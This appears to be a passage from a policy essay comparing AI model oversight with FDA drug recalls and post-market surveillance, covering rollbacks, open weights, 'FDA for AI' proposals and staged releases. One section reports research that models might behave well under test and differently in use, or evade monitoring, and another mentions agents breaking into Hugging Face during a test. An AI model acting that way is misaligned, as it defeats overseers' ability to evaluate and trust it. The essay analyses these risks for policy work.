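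The same speed can leave customers with no time to prepare. A company may have built its customer service on one model and tested hundreds of instructions on it. If the developer changes the model overnight, the replacement may put an answer in the wrong format or mishandle a refund. After the Fable order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out how many of their tools depended on such models and how they would keep operating without them. The FDA's rules address this for medical products by requiring a recall plan to consider the "continued availability of essential products", according to a copy published by the legal website Chan Robles.

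O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a way to plan for this nearly three years before the Fable order. Developers would prepare five kinds of measure:

- blocking particular users or groups;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- filtering its answers or removing features;
- prohibiting certain uses;
- shutting the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on user requests, and people then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for nearly everyone but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It warns customers and helps those who need a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who can order it, and to write the right to take these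 measures into customers' contracts. Philips could have used a plan like this to decide beforehand which patients should get replacement machines first.

A company that removes a model early may lose money and customers to less careful rivals. A graded set of measures reduces that loss, since the company can often limit a feature instead of withdrawing the whole product. The competitive pressure that remains is an argument for a regulator that can make every developer act.

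Rolling back also brings back the problems the new version had fixed. Suppose version 4 gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine in 2 of every million conversations. Version 5 fixes that but encourages self-harm in 1 of every million. Going back to version 4 would stop the encouragement of self-harm but restore the dosing errors. The developer might do better to keep version 5 and block the conversations most likely to go wrong until it can fix the model. It can make this choice quickly only if it has kept the old version's safety record and still has the computers to run that version.

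Sometimes no earlier version is safe. Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Amazon found with Fable, so replacing Fable with Opus 4.8 wouldn't have kept attackers from learning about them. A new developer may have no earlier model to return to. A rollback also prevents only future harm, since it can't delete code that the model has already written for a criminal or undo a break-in by an agent.

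### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them gets a complete working copy. The developer can delete the original files, but the copies keep working without any connection to its servers. The developer can also change the licence for future users, but someone who intends to commit a crime will ignore it.

In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model, and took them down within about a day because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic answers. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they soon put copies back online. Nobody showed that this model was dangerous, but the team could not have retrieved the copies if it had been.

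Hip implants are also hard to retrieve, but their number is fixed, and each removal leaves one fewer patient at risk. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it when asked. That would be an excellent recall for a device, but 1,000 copies of the model remain, and any of their owners can put it online for everyone else. People also make altered versions under new names, which a search for the original name would miss. A developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch, and users can often remove a model's safety training with a little further training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limited their proposal to models whose developers control access, and advised developers to keep that control.

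Recalling a model is also less effective when its users can switch to an open-weight one. According to aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model available to anyone in any country, within a day of the Fable suspension. Zhipu presented the suspension as a reason not to rely on American models.

European law covers both kinds of model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first, and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding. The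 Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks the same fines as a developer that fails to report a serious incident.

A recall request from the European Commission could work within hours for a hosted model, at least for users in the EU. For an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer stop distributing the weights, and the developer could ask download sites to delete them and warn businesses that had built products on them. Those steps would reduce accidental harm, because most businesses would probably comply, but they would do little about deliberate misuse. A regulator worried about misuse therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

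## Where does the comparison with general-purpose AI break down?

Most calls for an "FDA for AI" ask for what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Monitoring after release, like approval, depends on knowing what the product is, who uses it and which harms to look for, all of which are harder to know for general-purpose AI.

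### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

*Safe before sale*, a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes a detailed case for approval. They want developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe before putting it on the market, because a fault in the model can spread to every product that other companies build on it. In high-risk fields, each of those products would also need its own approval. The regulator would begin with light requirements and strict transparency, then tighten the requirements as it learned what to ask for.

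Stein and Dunlop also warned that the FDA's methods may miss abilities nobody expected a model to have, because the agency judges products in narrow uses. They added that the cost of compliance could favour large companies, and that a regulator that relies on industry for expertise can lose its independence. They cite the consultancy McKinsey, which advised the FDA on opioids while drug companies paid the firm to help sell them. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Dunlop said that people with bad intentions won't follow rules such as a requirement to label deepfakes. In 2024 Stein and colleagues, including Dunlop, proposed that after models are released, governments ask companies how much each industry uses them, what people use them for, and how often the models use tools such as web browsers.

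AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency. It argues that FDA-style review suits finished applications best. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but can't list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. For the underlying models, the report suggests learning from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system. It also warns against relying on monitoring alone, because the FDA has much more power over a company before approving its product than after the product goes on sale.

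Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, knows which harms to measure, can see that testing takes place, and can stop companies that skip it. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. They see the main obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release, and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. They don't regard either obstacle as permanent, since the US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but not approve them first, and the present system took most of a century to develop. They concede that learning gradually is dangerous if the worst harm comes early.

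AI Now's preference for reviewing applications makes sense for harms that depend on how people use a model, such as wrong doses from a medical chatbot. Such reviews would do little about dangers that come with the model itself. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a review of a tutoring app built on it is unlikely to reveal that.

The White House briefly considered the idea in 2026. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described a plan for officials to review new models before release, prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the plan to the FDA. But according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the draft order made the reviews voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump postponed the signing anyway, on 21 May, because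 he thought the order might slow American companies down. Görgen objects that the National Security Agency would have tested models in secret, while the FDA is a civilian agency whose decisions people can read and challenge in court.

In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States* (2026) that none has become law.

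Other proposals move away from the FDA model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration might settle on something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under the FDA, by contrast, a drug company must prove that its product is safe.

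### No fixed use or dose

A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses or doses, so a regulator can't test it against its intended use or write a complete label for it.

Doctors often depart from drug labels too. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in US doctors' offices were off-label, most of them with little scientific support. Doctors also prescribed fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant related to Mediator, off-label with another slimming drug, phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug but never the combination. In 1997 American doctors described 24 women who had developed heart valve disease while taking both, and fenfluramine left the market that year.

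Monitoring can therefore work without an approved use, as long as someone finds out how people used the product. The figures that Stein and colleagues want governments to request would help show this. Time spent with a chatbot is a rough substitute for dose, though asking for recipes for an hour carries different risks from asking for medical advice for the same time.

### Harm to people who never used the product

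A job applicant may not know that an AI model read their CV and ranked it last, and so can't report the ranking. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of a system, such as employers and banks, from the people they use it on, who often have less power and no way to opt out. Warnings also fail in these cases, because they reach the employer rather than the applicant, who bears the risk.

Antibiotics also harm people who never took them. Each course of treatment favours resistant bacteria, which can then infect someone else. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2019 that resistant infections killed more than 35,000 Americans a year. Reports of adverse reactions would miss nearly all of those deaths, so health agencies use hospital laboratory results to track the share of bacteria that resist each drug.

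The equivalent for hiring software would be to send employers identical applications under different names and compare the results. That could reveal discrimination without anyone having to report it, but it wouldn't identify the model responsible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses identifying models by embedding a recognisable pattern in each one's output. This works better for text and images than for rankings, and regulators would still have to decide how much tracing is compatible with privacy.

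### Deliberate misuse

An attacker looks for one request that works and then repeats it. Thousands of failed attacks in testing therefore offer little reassurance, because someone might publish a technique the next day that works nearly every time. Reporting and warnings are also less effective against misuse, since criminals don't report their successes or follow labels.

Opioid painkillers present a similar problem, because some people sell or misuse tablets that doctors prescribed for pain. US law requires distributors to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration, so the authorities don't have to wait for victims to come forward. But the data are useless if nobody acts on them. Over two years, distributors sent about 9 million opioid tablets to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. This was more than 22,000 tablets per resident, although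 some customers came from elsewhere.

In 2010 the maker of OxyContin made its tablets harder to crush, and many users switched to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) estimated that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death. An AI developer can watch for suspicious accounts much as a drug distributor watches for suspicious orders, but it also needs to know where blocked users go next. Some companies that run AI systems may misuse them. For that case, *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that a regulator collect the reports, as the FDA does, instead of leaving that to the company.

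### Models that act differently under test

A drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested, but Carpenter and Ezell point to research suggesting that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If that happened, more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because even 30 million harmless answers in tests would reveal little about the answers users got.

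Medicine has no close parallel to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, but the car industry does. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software recognised a laboratory test. University researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, where one car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The best way to catch this behaviour in AI models is likewise to observe them in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. A model that could recognise monitoring might evade this too, so researchers are also trying to detect such behaviour from a model's internal workings.

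Agents add a further difficulty because they can cause harm through actions as well as answers. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has access to a hospital's prescribing system. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) therefore argues that oversight must cover which tools an agent can use, which actions need a person's approval and who is accountable for the result. It suggests that the documents describing a medical model should also list its tools and permissions, which would make them more useful than a label that describes only the model.

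### Harm before release

Post-market surveillance begins when a product goes on sale, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug usually goes unused, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and use them.

Other parts of drug regulation do cover this period. In the US, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug in people, and must report unexpected serious reactions in the trials within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. In 2006 researchers in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men within a couple of hours of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. European regulators then advised researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

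Similar rules for AI would apply to training and internal use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually need permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and selling access to it. The government would have to know that training was taking place. Carpenter and Ezell note that data centres could detect the largest runs because they use so much computing power, but a small team modifying an existing model would be much harder to notice.

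### Versions that change every few months

Drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues had been on sale for a median of 4.2 years before their first safety event. If a developer replaces its model every six months, eight newer versions will have appeared in that time. Frequent replacement also spreads reports across versions. If eight versions each receive two reports of the same harm, none reaches the usual minimum of three, although there are 16 reports in all.

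Analysts can deal with the second problem by grouping related versions, then checking whether one of them stands out. Flu vaccines are a precedent. Manufacturers change the strains most years, and regulators accept the update without a large new trial but monitor each season's vaccine.

The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's oversight of such devices as strong overall but weaker after authorisation, when products that change need it most. The plans also cover only changes that the company foresaw, so they would be little help if a new general-purpose model had an ability its developer didn't expect.

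### Several models and tools in one chain

An AI accident may involve one company's model, a second company's app, a search tool and a wrong instruction from another agent. Each part may have worked as its maker intended. Investigators then struggle to identify the cause, and a regulator doesn't know what to recall. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 45 pairs among 10 components to 4,950 among 100.

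Drug safety staff face the same problem when two medicines interact. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 because it could cause fatal muscle breakdown. In 12 of the 31 US deaths reported by then, the patient was also taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. The pattern was visible because the reports listed both drugs. AI incident reports would likewise have to list every model and tool involved. *Beyond Training* similarly recommends monitoring the system as people use it, not as the developer first released it.

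Once investigators have that list, they can rerun the chain with one part changed, as Balendran and colleagues propose.

### No agreed measure of benefit

The AI Now Institute points out that AI has no agreed measure of whether a product works, and that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. This makes it hard to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and therefore whether to withdraw it. Withdrawing a model ends all its uses at once, so the regulator would have to weigh one known harm against thousands of benefits that nobody has measured.

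The most practical answer is to compare the product with its alternative one use at a time. The Ada Lovelace Institute imagines software that controls patients' oxygen slightly less well than staff but frees up their time. If staff can treat 500 of 1,000 patients and succeed with 98%, they help 490. If the software can treat all 1,000 and succeeds with 95%, it helps 950. A regulator could reasonably approve the software for hospitals short of staff and reject it elsewhere. It could also restrict a general-purpose model only in uses where harm outweighs benefit, which requires less knowledge than judging the whole model.

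### Where AI is easier to monitor

In some ways, AI is easier to monitor than drugs. A developer that hosts its own model can keep complete logs, replace a faulty version within hours, and ask the old and new versions the same questions. The answers vary from run to run, but the developer can repeat each question enough times to learn how often the model fails.

Exposure also builds up much faster for general-purpose AI than for drugs. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and causes a particular harm in 1 of every 10 million, or 100 cases daily. If people report 6% of them, the median reporting rate for drug reactions, the developer receives six reports a day. A drug that harmed 1 in 10 million users would cause an expected 0.1 cases among a million patients, so probably nobody would notice.

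Testing before release would struggle to find the same harm. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million realistic conversations without a single case to show that the rate was below 1 in 10 million. It could instead release the model to 1% of users first:

| | Everyone at once | 1% of users first |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Cases per day | 100 | 1 |
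| Reports per day | 6 | 0.06 |
| Expected time to three reports | Half a day | 50 days |
| Cases by then | 50 | 50 |
| Further cases if the response takes three days | 300 | 3 |

If people report 6% of cases, about 50 people on average are harmed by the third report, whether or not the release is gradual, because 3 divided by 0.06 is 50. A gradual release does greatly reduce the harm done while the company works out what to do. If people reported 30% of cases, the third report would come after about 10 cases, but the harm during the company's response would stay the same.

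The calculation assumes that people recognise the harm and that someone notices the three reports describe the same problem. Both are plausible if a chatbot tells users to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, but much less plausible if it gives slightly wrong tax advice.

### A harm that happens once

If a model helped someone release a deadly virus, the first report would be of the disaster itself, and there would be no series of cases to compare.

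Even a billion conversations a day provide little evidence about how often catastrophes occur. If a year passes without one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per 365 billion conversations, which is still three catastrophes a year. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen less than once a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same models and users throughout.

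Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that insurance and compensation depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and that no one could pay for a catastrophe. It therefore calls for governments to require licensing and independent testing before deployment. Carpenter and Ezell, however, warn that being able to imagine a terrible outcome doesn't justify the strictest possible rule. They say regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

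Tests before release can miss dangers that the testers didn't imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The best alternative to learning from a series of disasters is to measure whether a model can complete the steps that lead to one. Suppose an attack requires five steps and a model can complete each of them half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five in about 3% of attempts. If the next model completes each step 80% of the time, the figure rises to about 33%. A regulator could see that increase before anyone attempted an attack, and require stronger safeguards or block the model's release. Governments already control research on dangerous viruses through permits and secure laboratories instead of waiting for reports of infections. But measuring steps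 only works for routes to disaster that somebody has already thought of.
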